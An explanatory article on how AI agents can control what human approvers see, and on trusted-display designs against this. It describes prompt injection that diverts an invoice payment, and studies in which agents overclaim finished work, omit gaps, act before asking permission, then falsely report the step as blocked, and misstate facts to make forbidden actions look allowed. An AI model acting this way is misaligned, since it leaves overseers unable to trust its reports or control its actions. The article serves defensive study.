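# Human approval of AI agent actions when the agent writes what the reviewer sees

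## How an agent can decide what its reviewer knows

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser, a payment service or a command line. Because an agent can send money or delete files in its user's name, many products make it stop before a consequential step and show an approval prompt, a screen or message that asks a person to allow or refuse the step. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026.

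Such a prompt protects the user only if the person answering it knows what the action is. In many systems, that person learns about the action from the agent's narration, which is the agent's own description of what it is about to do. Nothing forces the narration to match the action, so a mistaken, hijacked or dishonest agent can get approval for something other than what the reviewer read.

### One invoice, from tool call to payment

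In an invented example, a small firm asks its agent to pay a 480-euro invoice from a supplier, Brandt Paper. The agent opens the invoice, finds the account number and issues a tool call, which is the exact instruction to the payment service: pay 480.00 euros to the account ending 3187, with reference 2207. The software that runs the agent requires approval for payments, so it holds the call and shows the firm's bookkeeper a prompt: "Pay Brandt Paper's invoice 2207, 480 euros?" The bookkeeper clicks "Approve", the software releases the call, and the money leaves the firm's account.

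Real toolkits work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of documentation for developers, describes a run that records an interruption instead of executing the tool, then returns the interruption with a saved state. The developer's application approves or rejects the pending call, and the run resumes from the saved state. The developer decides what the person sees during the pause, and can show almost nothing. OpenAI's sample code prints only the name of the waiting tool, "cancel_order", without the order number, and then approves the call automatically. The sample is meant to demonstrate the mechanism, and for cybersecurity work the same page recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact proposed action.

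When an agent operates a screen, even the tool call may contain very little. Google's Computer Use tool lets its Gemini models control a browser, phone or desktop. Its documentation describes a click as a pair of coordinates plus an "intent", a sentence in which the model explains the click. If the firm's agent worked this way, the payee and amount would be in a web form, and the final call would be just a click on "Send". Google's sample instructions tell the model to enter the recipient and amount, then stop and ask the user to confirm before that click. The model that filled in the form therefore also writes the confirmation question. The bookkeeper could check the form if the application displays it, but the call would not show the payee or amount.

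Other products show the description next to the action itself. The permission prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command that will run (`npm test`). A reviewer who understands the command can check the description against it.

### Where the approval can go wrong

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) locates the failures of approval in three places: what the human sees, what the human's device signs, and what executes afterwards. Many systems collect only a click, with no signature, so for them the second place is what the click covers. The invoice example illustrates all three.

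Suppose the tool call names an account ending 9042, which belongs to a thief, but the prompt still reads "Pay Brandt Paper's invoice 2207, 480 euros?" The display has failed because the bookkeeper approved the wording of the prompt, while the payment service acts on the tool call.

Or suppose the prompt is accurate and the bookkeeper understands it, but the software records the click as permission to use the payment tool for the rest of the session. An hour later, the agent pays 4,800 euros to someone else without prompting the bookkeeper again.

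Finally, a different call may run after approval, even if the prompt and the recorded approval are both correct. An approval can wait in a saved state for hours, and anyone able to edit that state can change the account number before the payment goes out. The defence is binding, which ties an approval to one exact action so that it can't be used for another. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a study of such failures in coding agents, describes one design that compares the recipient and the amount again at dispatch. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms, and four of them allowed changes to the call after approval.

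However, binding an approval to a specific call doesn't help when the display is false. If the bookkeeper approves a call that pays account 9042 after reading a misleading description of it, the money goes to account 9042 even if the approval is perfectly bound.

### Why a narration may be false

The agent may simply be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that agents are known to call real tools with incorrect values and to misrepresent what tools returned. The firm's agent might copy an account number from another supplier's invoice and sincerely describe the result as a payment to Brandt Paper. If the agent instead misreads 480 as 4,800 and the prompt reads "4,800 euros", there is no display failure, because the narration matches the call, and the bookkeeper has a fair chance of spotting the mistake.

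An attacker can divert the agent from its user's task by planting text in material the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. The invoice could contain a line, invisible to a human reader, telling the agent to use account 9042 and to describe the payment in the usual way. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable.

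The third possibility is a model that pursues something its user did not ask for. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by AI systems as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system, and treats it as a risk that experiments have already demonstrated. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine frontier models in 28 professional scenarios, pairing neutral settings with ones that added pressure, incentive or opportunity to deceive. Susceptibility varied greatly with the task and conditions, and a model that rarely deceived in the neutral setting could still prove susceptible under pressure. For example, an agent whose operator scores it on invoices cleared might pay Brandt Paper although the firm is disputing the bill, and write a prompt that is true but omits the dispute. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective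 disclosure can change a person's decision without any false statement, so "false narration" has to include narration that is true but misleading.

The same work stresses the distinction between reliability failures and strategic deception, and for many purposes that is right. A developer who wants to repair the agent needs to know which one occurred. An attacker's text is also likely to be more convincing than an honest mistake, because the attacker may well have chosen the wording to get past a reviewer. Asking the agent to check its work might correct a mistake, but a hijacked agent can repeat what it said.

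When the money goes to the wrong account, the bookkeeper sees a sentence that does not match the call to the payment service, and the sentence does not show how the mismatch arose. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) therefore covers prompt injection, poisoned tools and a compromised model with a single threat model, in which the adversary controls everything the agent does and writes. It concludes that a reviewer who trusts the narration has "no reliable signal". An honest but mistaken agent is a milder case, and a display that withstands the adversary also withstands the mistake because it does not take its facts from the agent.

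### Two numbers for a meaningful approval

Counting the bad actions an approval step stops is not enough to judge it, because a reviewer who refuses everything stops all of them but makes the agent useless. Hossain and colleagues therefore report two rates. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless requests that they approve. Approval is meaningful to the extent that the unsafe rate is low while the legitimate rate stays high. Refusing everything scores 0% on both, approving everything scores 100%, and a coin toss scores about 50%, because none of these policies depends on whether a request is good or bad.

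In one arm of the study, 20 volunteers each judged six harmful and six harmless requests through a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. They approved 66 of the 120 harmful requests (55.0%) and 110 of the 120 harmless ones (91.7%). The gap of nearly 37 points means the short descriptions carried some information, but approving more than half of the harmful requests is a poor result for a safeguard. These volunteers had nothing else to do for about 20 minutes, and half the requests they saw were harmful. Someone who meets one harmful request among hundreds of routine ones may well do worse.

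### Identical text

The agent's descriptions carry no information if the honest call and the diverted call get the same one. In the bookkeeper example, the agent would send "Pay Brandt Paper's invoice 2207, 480 euros?" both when the call pays account 3187, the honest one, and when it diverts the money to account 9042.

1. The bookkeeper decides from the text of the prompt. The method does not matter: it may be careful, hasty or random. Whatever it is, it gives each possible text some chance of approval.
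2. The honest call and the diverted call arrive with the same text.
3. The chance of approval is therefore the same for both.
4. Over many such prompts, the unsafe approval rate equals the legitimate approval rate, apart from luck. Any extra caution that lowers one lowers the other by the same amount.

The same conclusion follows from probabilities. Suppose one in fifty of these payments is diverted. Before reading the prompt, the bookkeeper should put the chance of harm at 2%. The same text would have appeared whether or not the payment was diverted, so reading it, however carefully, should not change that estimate.

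Kodathala and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a test of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. The protocol includes a form for asking the user questions, which passes on whatever message the tool's server supplies. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced byte-for-byte identical requests, and both payments ran after the answer "accept". The untrusted author in this test was the server rather than the agent, but that makes no difference to the person reading the request.

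They also gave agents' narrations to 15 language models acting as approvers. When the attack lay in an added recipient or a forged description, the models approved every attack and every harmless request, as step 4 predicts for a reader who is willing to approve the harmless version. The models caught 96% of attacks that used look-alike web addresses, because the narration repeated the suspicious address. Across all the attacks, they caught 30% from the narration and 98% from a card that trusted software had built from the tool call. These figures describe models and cannot stand in for human catch rates. They do show that the argument applies in full when the agent keeps the telling detail out of the text, and only in part when the detail slips through.

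A bookkeeper knows more than what is in the prompt. They may know that Brandt Paper has sent nothing this month, or they could perhaps settle the matter by phoning the supplier. The argument still holds, because in both cases the bookkeeper relies on a fact that the agent did not write. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that a human in the loop is a solution only if that human "can independently see into the loop".

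### Reveal, read and recognise

Independent facts on the screen are a necessary start, but somebody still has to use them. A rough way to keep the parts apart is the following product, which is this reference's own simplification and not a result from the literature:

chance of catching a bad action = chance that the display reveals it × chance that the reviewer then reads it × chance that the reviewer then recognises it

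Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Suppose the firm's new prompt includes the real account number in 90% of diverted payments, the bookkeeper reads that line half the time, and on reading it recognises a wrong account 40% of the time. The chance of a catch is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%. Training the bookkeeper to read every line would double this to 36%. With the old prompt, which contains only the agent's sentence, the first factor is zero, so the chance of a catch is zero even if the bookkeeper's reading and recognition are perfect. The chance is also zero if the bookkeeper has no idea what Brandt Paper's account number is, because the last factor is then zero even when the prompt accurately shows "9042".

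In practice, reviewers do fail to read what they are shown or to recognise an attack. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to a coding agent can trigger dozens of prompts, and that people worn down by them approve without looking, which is known as approval fatigue. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% perceived an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it. These percentages do not separate people who never looked from people who looked and did not understand, though the drop from the first to the second suggests that people can sense an attack without being able to identify it. Weng's design also treats comprehension as a separate problem, promising a faithful display but explicitly leaving human understanding of it out of scope.

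The product doesn't include cases where a reviewer may refuse a bad payment by luck. The factors also affect one another, since a longer display can reveal more but be read less. And the product gives information only about the unsafe approval rate. If the bookkeeper approves every payment they don't flag, an 18% chance of a catch means an unsafe approval rate of 82%. The approval rate for legitimate payments must be measured separately, because people also flag harmless payments.

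Three remedies address different parts of this chain. Raw-value rendering replaces the agent's narration with the actual values of the tool call, displayed by trusted software. Ideally, the software displays them over a trusted path, a channel that other programs cannot imitate or alter. An independent summarizer is a second model that describes the action from the record, a log the agent cannot change, without relying on the agent's narration. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, here approving or refusing the payment, and a judge decides.

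## How accurate agents' reports are and whether people notice errors

An approval prompt that relies on the agent's description can reveal a bad action only if the description is accurate. Several studies from 2026 compared agents' accounts of their work with records of what they did. Most looked at the reports agents write after finishing a job. The rates they found don't apply exactly to approval prompts, which come before the action. But the same models write both, and people often approve the next step based on the report about the last one.

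Suppose the firm's bookkeeper asks the agent to check 40 supplier invoices against the firm's list of bank accounts before a payment run. The agent opens 25 of them and then asks for permission to pay. If it writes "I found no problems" without mentioning the other 15, that is an omission. If it writes "I checked all 40 invoices", that is overclaiming. The same sentence would be a deliberate falsehood if the agent had already noted the 15 unopened invoices in its reasoning and wrote the sentence to get the payments approved. A reviewer with a log of opened files can detect the omission and the overclaim, but can't tell a deliberate falsehood from a careless one, because the log and the sentence are identical in both cases.

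### What final reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how many of an agent's tool calls its final report leaves out. They studied 5,115 sessions that had both a final report and a log of tool calls. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. They split each report into separate claims, matched each claim to at most one tool call, and counted the calls that no claim matched. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the calls.

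The 91% figure mostly measures how much reports condense the log, not how often they are wrong. The median session contained 59 calls, and the median report contained only four claims. Each claim could match only one call, so "I updated the twelve configuration files" would count as reporting a single edit. A log also includes every file the agent opened or searched, which few readers want listed.

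The researchers also gave a language model only the reports and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log. Readers of the reports therefore learn little about how the agent reached its result. A report that omits more of the log is also only a weak sign of problems with the agent's work. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the log.

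In 2,327 sessions the agent had also stated a plan, so the researchers could compare the plan, the log and the report. When the agent followed its plan, the report tended to match the log. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log (the correlation was 0.55). A person who had approved the plan and then read such a report would find roughly what they expected. The measure is coarse, with only about four claims per report, and it covers the types and order of actions, not whether the work succeeded.

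Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure overclaiming. A model acting as judge found no support in the log for 35.3% of claims. But the researchers agreed with the judge on only 56% of the 99 claims they coded by hand, and they drew no conclusion from the judge's figure. Their study can therefore detect omission, but its evidence on overclaiming is limited to individual cases. In one, the agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run them.

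### Claims that the record contradicts

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of overclaiming in ordinary work. It uses SWE-chat, as the narration study does, so the two are not independent, but people rather than a model judged the claims. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random, took at most one report from each, and kept the 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared the claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgements. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records could establish.

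By that definition, 162 of the 435 reports (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 of those contained three or more. The definition covers overclaiming broadly, including miscounts and wrong explanations, regardless of why the agent made the claim. It excludes pure omissions because the researchers judged only what a report asserted.

Yang and colleagues examined the kinds of errors in a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated the success of its work. Many of these claims accompanied real accomplishments. In one case, an agent merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project. In another, an agent described a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy", but the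 health check had examined the old version. In either case, a reviewer who asked for evidence would have received only genuine evidence.

Fixing such a problem took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These figures cover only errors that users caught.

The rates were higher still in a set of long, tedious tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or to vet a set of mathematical proofs. They ran each of 12 models 20 times on each of five reviews. One model refused three of the reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. Every collection was small enough for the models to process in full. The scoring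 was generous, since an agent got credit for a file if its tool results contained a single line found only in that file.

Even so, agents left at least one file completely unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Their reports on those 774 runs break down as follows:

| What the report said about coverage | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
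| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

A reader would therefore have been misled about coverage in 622 of the 1,140 runs (54.6%). The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, so the agents had little reason to think coverage was unimportant to the user.

This design counts omissions separately from false claims, which changes how the models compare. When Grok-4.6 left a review incomplete, it falsely claimed full coverage 9.8% of the time and didn't mention the gap 65.9% of the time, so about three quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59.0% of its incomplete runs but never simply left the gap unmentioned. Grok therefore ranks far ahead when only false claims are counted, but Opus ranks ahead when omissions are counted too.

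The false claims also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew that the review was partial.

The study defines overclaiming without regard to intent, so it cannot detect deliberate falsehood. Its rates also depend on the tasks. The researchers made the reviews demanding after simpler collections failed to produce overclaiming reliably, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. For everyday coding, the 37.2% from SWE-chat is probably the better guide.

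Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because a grading system that has access only to a convincing report rewards the agent for appearing to have finished the work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% and did not mention that the review was incomplete in another 45.2%.

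### An activity log or a reminder before the report

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested whether agents give false reports because they lose track of what they did. If so, giving them a list of their actions should fix most of the errors. The study used four open-weight models. Each agent worked on a simulated office task in which one fact, such as a note about who owned a server, determined whether the agent was allowed to take a certain action. A judge model compared the final report with the log and labelled it candid, omitted or misrepresented, so omissions were counted separately from false statements.

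In 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the model, agents read the fact that made an action forbidden and took the action anyway. Some then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. When the reviewer refused, these agents typically reported that they could not complete the task because permission had been denied. Such a prompt is particularly misleading because it looks routine, and refusing it gives the reviewer the impression that nothing happened, even though the agent has already, for example, shut down a server.

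In 1,081 episodes in which an agent knowingly crossed the line in this sense, 70% of the reports were false after such a late request, compared with 8% otherwise. Part of that gap comes from differences between the models. One model, Muse-Glimmer, wrote false reports about 70% of the time whether or not it had asked late. After adjusting for the model and the type of task, Fayyazi and colleagues still found that a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

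The researchers then inserted the true activity log just before the agent wrote its report. In the episodes with late requests, the share of false reports fell only from 80% to 71%, so the lack of a list of actions did not explain most of them. They also tried a plain reminder, and concluded that none of their measures at the reporting stage reliably reduced the number of misreported violations.

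A more structured request gave the agent a template with four fields: what it had accomplished, the evidence, the limitations, and the next action. This cut false reports from 80% to 31% on Muse-Glimmer but raised them from 16% to 42% on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model. One transcript suggests why. The agent had used a colleague's personal access token, and its ordinary report left that out. With the template, it filled the limitations field with a false statement that no step had encountered a policy violation. The benefit on Muse-Glimmer nearly disappeared in a later test where late requests were rare, with false report rates of 31% without the template and 29% with it.

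These transcripts come closer than the other studies to showing deliberate falsehood, because they include the agents' written reasoning. In one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had deployed software without approval, then reported that the deployment could not proceed. It had the correct information when it wrote the false statement, which rules out ignorance. This doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive, however, and a model's written reasoning may have little influence on its report.

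Fayyazi and colleagues also looked at false statements that agents made before acting, which are the closest to an approval prompt. They examined 894 changes made by four older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, in simulated customer-service conversations. Of these changes, 227 broke the company's policy and 667 were permitted. The agent had told the customer something false that made the change look permissible before 26% of the changes that broke policy and before none of the permitted ones. In one conversation, the agent said a booking made three days earlier had been made within the last 24 hours, got the customer's confirmation, and cancelled the booking with a full refund.

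The researchers call this fabricating the authorization, but an honest mistake could produce the same pattern. An agent that miscalculates a booking's age will misstate the age and cancel the booking when it should not. Either way, the false statement appeared exactly when a true one would have led to a refusal.

### What users notice and complain about

People who use agents regularly catch some false reports. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out accounts of an agent mishandling a task it had been given, then sorted the resulting 6,623 reported failures into 23 categories. In 679 of the failures (10.3%), the agent had misrepresented what it did, for example by reporting that it had updated a file when it had not. This was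 the fourth most common category, after agents running on without progress, ignoring instructions and departing from an agreed plan.

The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport. Users post only about false reports they notice, and a dramatic one may attract several posts. The method therefore mostly detects overclaiming and will miss many omissions. A user who writes that an agent "lied" doesn't know its intent any better than anyone else does.

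Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the categories. The failures that users considered most serious, including misreported execution, were also the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. But the remedy users tended to propose for misrepresentation, checking the work by hand, fits the other evidence. One participant routinely read the actual code changes before accepting them, rather than trust the agent's summary.

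### The experiment with 303 participants

Complaints come from people who noticed something, so they don't show how many people notice nothing. To measure that, an experimenter has to know that every participant received a false or manipulated result. Li and colleagues had 303 participants each do three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing fares, with a compromised agent. The instructions encouraged participants to concentrate on the work and did not mention an attack.

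After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted anyone who answered "Yes" or "Unsure" as having perceived the attack, and anyone who also correctly described how it worked as having identified it. 8.6% of participants perceived the attack, and 2.7% identified it.

Both figures apply only to the group with the weakest warning, a notice shown once at the start. They also appear to be shares of tasks, although the paper describes them as shares of participants. Its tables are consistent with participants noticing 47 attacks in 549 tasks (three tasks for each of 183 people). Across all the warning conditions, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed at least one attack. The share of tasks is more useful for assessing approvals, because an attacker needs only one bad action to be approved.

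Neither figure is a catch rate, because neither counts refused payments. The 8.6% may be too high, since it includes people who were only unsure, and the question they answered hinted at a problem. The 2.7% is too strict a measure, because a bookkeeper can refuse a payment to the wrong account without knowing how the account number got there. Every task contained an attack, so the experiment has no equivalent of the legitimate approval rate and can't show how often people would have found something odd in an honest agent's work.

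Participants' confidence in their own vigilance did not predict how many attacks they perceived. Before the tasks, about three quarters said they often checked AI output, and a similar share felt confident that they could spot problems. Participants with high confidence perceived 8.0% of the attacks, compared with 8.9% for those with lower confidence, a difference well within chance. Participants rated a medical task the most dangerous of the nine, yet perceived only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

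Technical experts did no better than other people at noticing attacks. With the opening notice, they perceived 6.8% of attacks, against 9.6% for the others, and they were slightly behind under the other warnings too. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox" and argue that experts judge the quality of the output but trust the process that produced it. That explanation is plausible, but the gap is too small to support it. Experts perceived the attack in about 14 of 207 tasks and the others in about 33 of 342, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts' background was in computing, and an accountant who knows a supplier's bank details might do much better at checking a payment.

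### Which warnings helped

Each participant saw one of three warnings:

| Warning | Attacks perceived |
|---|---|
| A notice shown once at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response from the agent | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious, and required an acknowledgement | 25.0% |

The opening notice was nearly useless, and only 24% of the people who received it remembered seeing it. The two stronger warnings worked much better, though the difference between them could be due to chance. The alert may also have led people to say they had noticed something odd only because they had been told about it. That effect is harder to credit for the rise in correct identification, from 2.7% with the opening notice to 17.2% with the alert.

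The groups may not have been comparable. The method section describes three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The alert also appeared at the right moment, which may not happen in real products. A product would need software to detect suspicious output, and the alert would not help against attacks that the software missed.

The benefit of the alert depended on the task. Perception rose from 6.3% to 40% when people were checking a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel fares and from 9.3% to 15% for email. The individual percentages are rough because the alert group had only about 20 people per task, but the contrast is large. Li and colleagues attribute it to the effort of checking. People can see an odd spelling in a letter, but they can't tell that a fare is ten dollars too high until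 they find the real price. An alert gives people a reason to look, but it helps far less if the fact they need is somewhere else.

Participants who missed the attack often reported trusting the agent more afterwards, and the increase was more pronounced among those who had received the reminder or the alert. One participant wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Such participants took the warning as evidence that somebody was keeping watch, even though the attack had just succeeded.

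## Trusted paths and secure displays in computers

An alert is only useful if it comes from software the person has reason to trust, but almost any program that can draw on a screen can draw an alert. Fake login screens exploited this problem long before AI agents existed. On a shared computer, an attacker leaves a program running that fills the screen with an exact copy of the login form. The next user types a name and password. The program saves both, displays "Incorrect password" and exits, and the real login form appears. The user assumes they mistyped, tries again and gets in.

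The fake program can draw anything that the real login software can draw, so looking more carefully would not have helped. The user cannot tell which of two identical screens is genuine, just as a reviewer cannot distinguish two payments described by the same sentence. The user needs something that the fake program cannot produce.

### The secure attention key

The US Department of Defense (1985) made this a formal requirement in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The criteria sort systems into classes of increasing assurance. Systems in class B2 and above must provide a trusted path between the user and the trusted part of the operating system for logging in. In B2, only the user may open this path. Class B3 also requires the path for other sensitive operations, such as changing a security level. In B3, the trusted software may open the path too, but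 users must be able to distinguish it unmistakably from every other channel.

The usual way for a user to open such a path is a secure attention key, a key combination that ordinary programs cannot intercept. On Windows it is Ctrl+Alt+Delete, and it works like this:

1. When the computer starts, the login software reserves the combination with the kernel, the core of the operating system. No ordinary program can reserve it afterwards.
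2. The user presses the keys. The signal reaches the kernel first, as every key press does.
3. The kernel recognises the combination and alerts the login software. The program on the screen never receives the keys.
4. The login software switches to a separate desktop, where ordinary programs can neither draw nor read what the user types.
5. The user enters the password there.

If a fake login box fills the screen, pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete removes it from view, but this protects only users who press the keys. A fake form can leave out the instruction to press them and collect the password of anyone who doesn't notice the omission. Many Windows computers no longer require the key press at sign-in. A compromised kernel could also defeat the method by ignoring the keys or drawing the fake form itself.

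### Windows, Qubes OS and Android

When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows by default dims the screen and shows the request on a similar separate desktop, where the user's other programs cannot cover it, change its wording or click "Yes". The request names the program and its publisher but doesn't describe what the program will do with the rights, so a user who approves an installer approves everything the installer then does.

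Malware can still imitate the effect by darkening a picture of the screen and drawing a false request on top. Clicking "Yes" on the imitation gains the malware nothing, because Windows grants the rights only through the real request. But if the imitation asks for an administrator's password and the user types it, the malware gets it.

Qubes OS, an operating system built for security, labels windows all the time instead of interrupting the user. It runs groups of programs in separate virtual machines, and the user gives each machine a colour, perhaps red for general browsing and green for banking. A trusted part of the system draws a border in that colour around every window. A web page in the red machine could copy the bank's site and add a painted green frame, but the real red border would still surround it. By default, Qubes also stops programs from filling the whole screen, because they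 could then paint an entire false desktop. The border shows only where a window comes from, so it doesn't protect against a false statement inside a green window. It also helps only users who look at it and remember what the colours mean.

Both systems depend on trusted software at the core of the computer. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes a phone feature meant to work even if an attacker controls the kernel. An app supplies a short text, such as a payment request, and software in a protected area of the phone's hardware displays it. If the user confirms, the phone signs the text with a key that works only after such a confirmation. For a payment, the app then sends the signed text to the bank.

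Android's *Protected confirmation implementation* sets rules for phone makers that cover the user's answer as well as what the screen shows. No component under the kernel's control may be able to drive the wire to a physical confirmation button. The prompt must ignore all input for at least one second after it appears, so that the user doesn't answer it with a tap meant for something else. Notifications may not cover the prompt. If the whole text does not fit on the screen, the phone must cancel the transaction, which stops an attacker from pushing the important part out of view.

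The app writes the text, so the text can be false even when the app follows all these rules. The app can also attach extra data that the user never sees, and the signature covers both. Android's guide for developers warns that the user has confirmed only the visible text, and that the bank must never assume the extra data matches it. Suppose an app displays "Pay Brandt Paper 480 euros?" and puts the thief's account, 9042, in the extra data. The phone displays the sentence faithfully and the signature is valid, but a bank that takes the account number from the extra data pays the thief. Android's *ConfirmationPrompt*, the reference page for the feature, recommends that the bank generate the text it expects and compare it with the text the user confirmed. This comparison protects the account number only if the text includes it. An agent that writes its own approval prompts can likewise write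 a false one, and even a perfect display would show it unchanged.

### Whether Android still supports it

Google (2018) launched Protected Confirmation as an optional part of Android 9, first on the Pixel 3 and Pixel 3 XL, and said it was working with other manufacturers. In January 2024, a Spanish-language news story, *Google baraja retirar una proteccion de Android para las transacciones* (2024), reported that Google was considering dropping the feature, which had barely spread beyond its own Pixel phones.

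An undated note in Android's source code says the feature is deprecated, which means that Google discourages its use and may remove it. The note attributes this to the work required of phone makers, who each had to maintain a large amount of their own screen code in the protected area and could not share one version. Few app developers had used the feature. They had other ways to confirm a user's intent, such as keys that work only after the user unlocks them, which the note describes as less secure but more widespread.

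The status of Protected Confirmation for apps is less clear. A change recorded in OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* removed the deprecation warnings from the functions that apps call, describing them as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Android's reference page, last updated on 13 February 2026, still lists the functions without a deprecation warning, with a note that the necessary hardware may be missing. Apps can therefore still use Protected Confirmation on phones that support it, but building a new approval system that depends on it would be unwise. Bank code devices and cryptocurrency hardware wallets avoid the phone makers' problem by putting the trusted display, a screen whose content only trusted software can set, in a separate device.

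### What you see is what you sign

Designers of electronic signatures call this goal "what you see is what you sign", meaning that a person who signs a contract should commit only to the content on the screen. This is difficult even on a computer free of malware, because the software signs the bytes of a file, while the person sees a picture that a viewer makes from those bytes, and one file can produce several pictures.

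Scheibelhofer (2001), in *What You See Is What You Sign*, describes two ways a document can mislead the person signing it, even when the viewer works as designed. The document can contain white text on a white background, so that the person signs a clause without seeing it. It can also contain a macro, a small program inside the document, that displays different content depending on the date.

Scheibelhofer rejects showing the file exactly as the computer stores it, because most people cannot read a file in that form, and even a string of bits needs a convention for how to draw ones and zeros. Since no view of the data is neutral, the most one can ask is that different presentations convey the same meaning. For example, a German reader takes "1.500 euros" as fifteen hundred euros and an Irish reader takes it as one and a half, although both see every character. Showing the raw values in an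 agent's tool call has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Scheibelhofer's solution separates a document's content from its appearance. The content is in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data, for example as a price or a buyer's name, without specifying how it should look. A second file, the stylesheet, turns the data into a readable page. Before anyone signs the document, the software checks that it is of a known type, finds a stylesheet for that type and the device in use, and verifies that a trusted authority has signed the stylesheet. If the device cannot display some of the content, the software must refuse the document or at least warn the user. If a ministry issued the stylesheet for sales contracts, for example, nobody else could influence how a contract looked, including the person who drafted it.

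The design also includes a check on the reader, covering matters such as colour blindness and the languages the person understands, because even a correct display can fail. The scheme needs a separate stylesheet for every pairing of document type and device, so 20 types on three devices would need 60. That is manageable for contracts and certificates, where documents of one type all have the same fields. A payment call is similar, with fixed fields for payee, account and amount. A shell script that an agent has just written has no such fields, and no authority could prepare a stylesheet that explained its effects.

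### Signing without a screen

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that publishes standards for logging in without passwords, has applied the same principle to single transactions. Its *FIDO Transaction Confirmation* (2020) describes a procedure that uses an authenticator, the component that holds the user's signing key, such as a fingerprint reader in a phone or a small security key. When a user starts a payment, the bank sends the transaction text with a new random challenge. The user reads and confirms the text, and the authenticator signs a response that includes a hash of the text, a short value that changes if any character changes. The bank checks the signature and makes the payment.

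When an authenticator has no display, the FIDO Alliance allows privileged software, typically the browser or operating system, to draw the text and pass only its hash to the authenticator. Malware that changes the screen can then show the user "480 euros to Brandt Paper" while the authenticator signs the hash of a different payment. *Secure display for FIDO transaction confirmation* (2018) demonstrated such an attack, in which malicious apps exploited the difference between the displayed and the actual transaction to get false payments confirmed. It found that most authenticators lacked a trusted display.

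The signature looks equally convincing in either case. It proves that the user's key signed this text, but unless something protected the screen, it doesn't prove that the user could have read the text. The standard therefore lets the bank look up what kind of display an authenticator has, and a cautious bank could refuse large payments from authenticators with the weaker kind.

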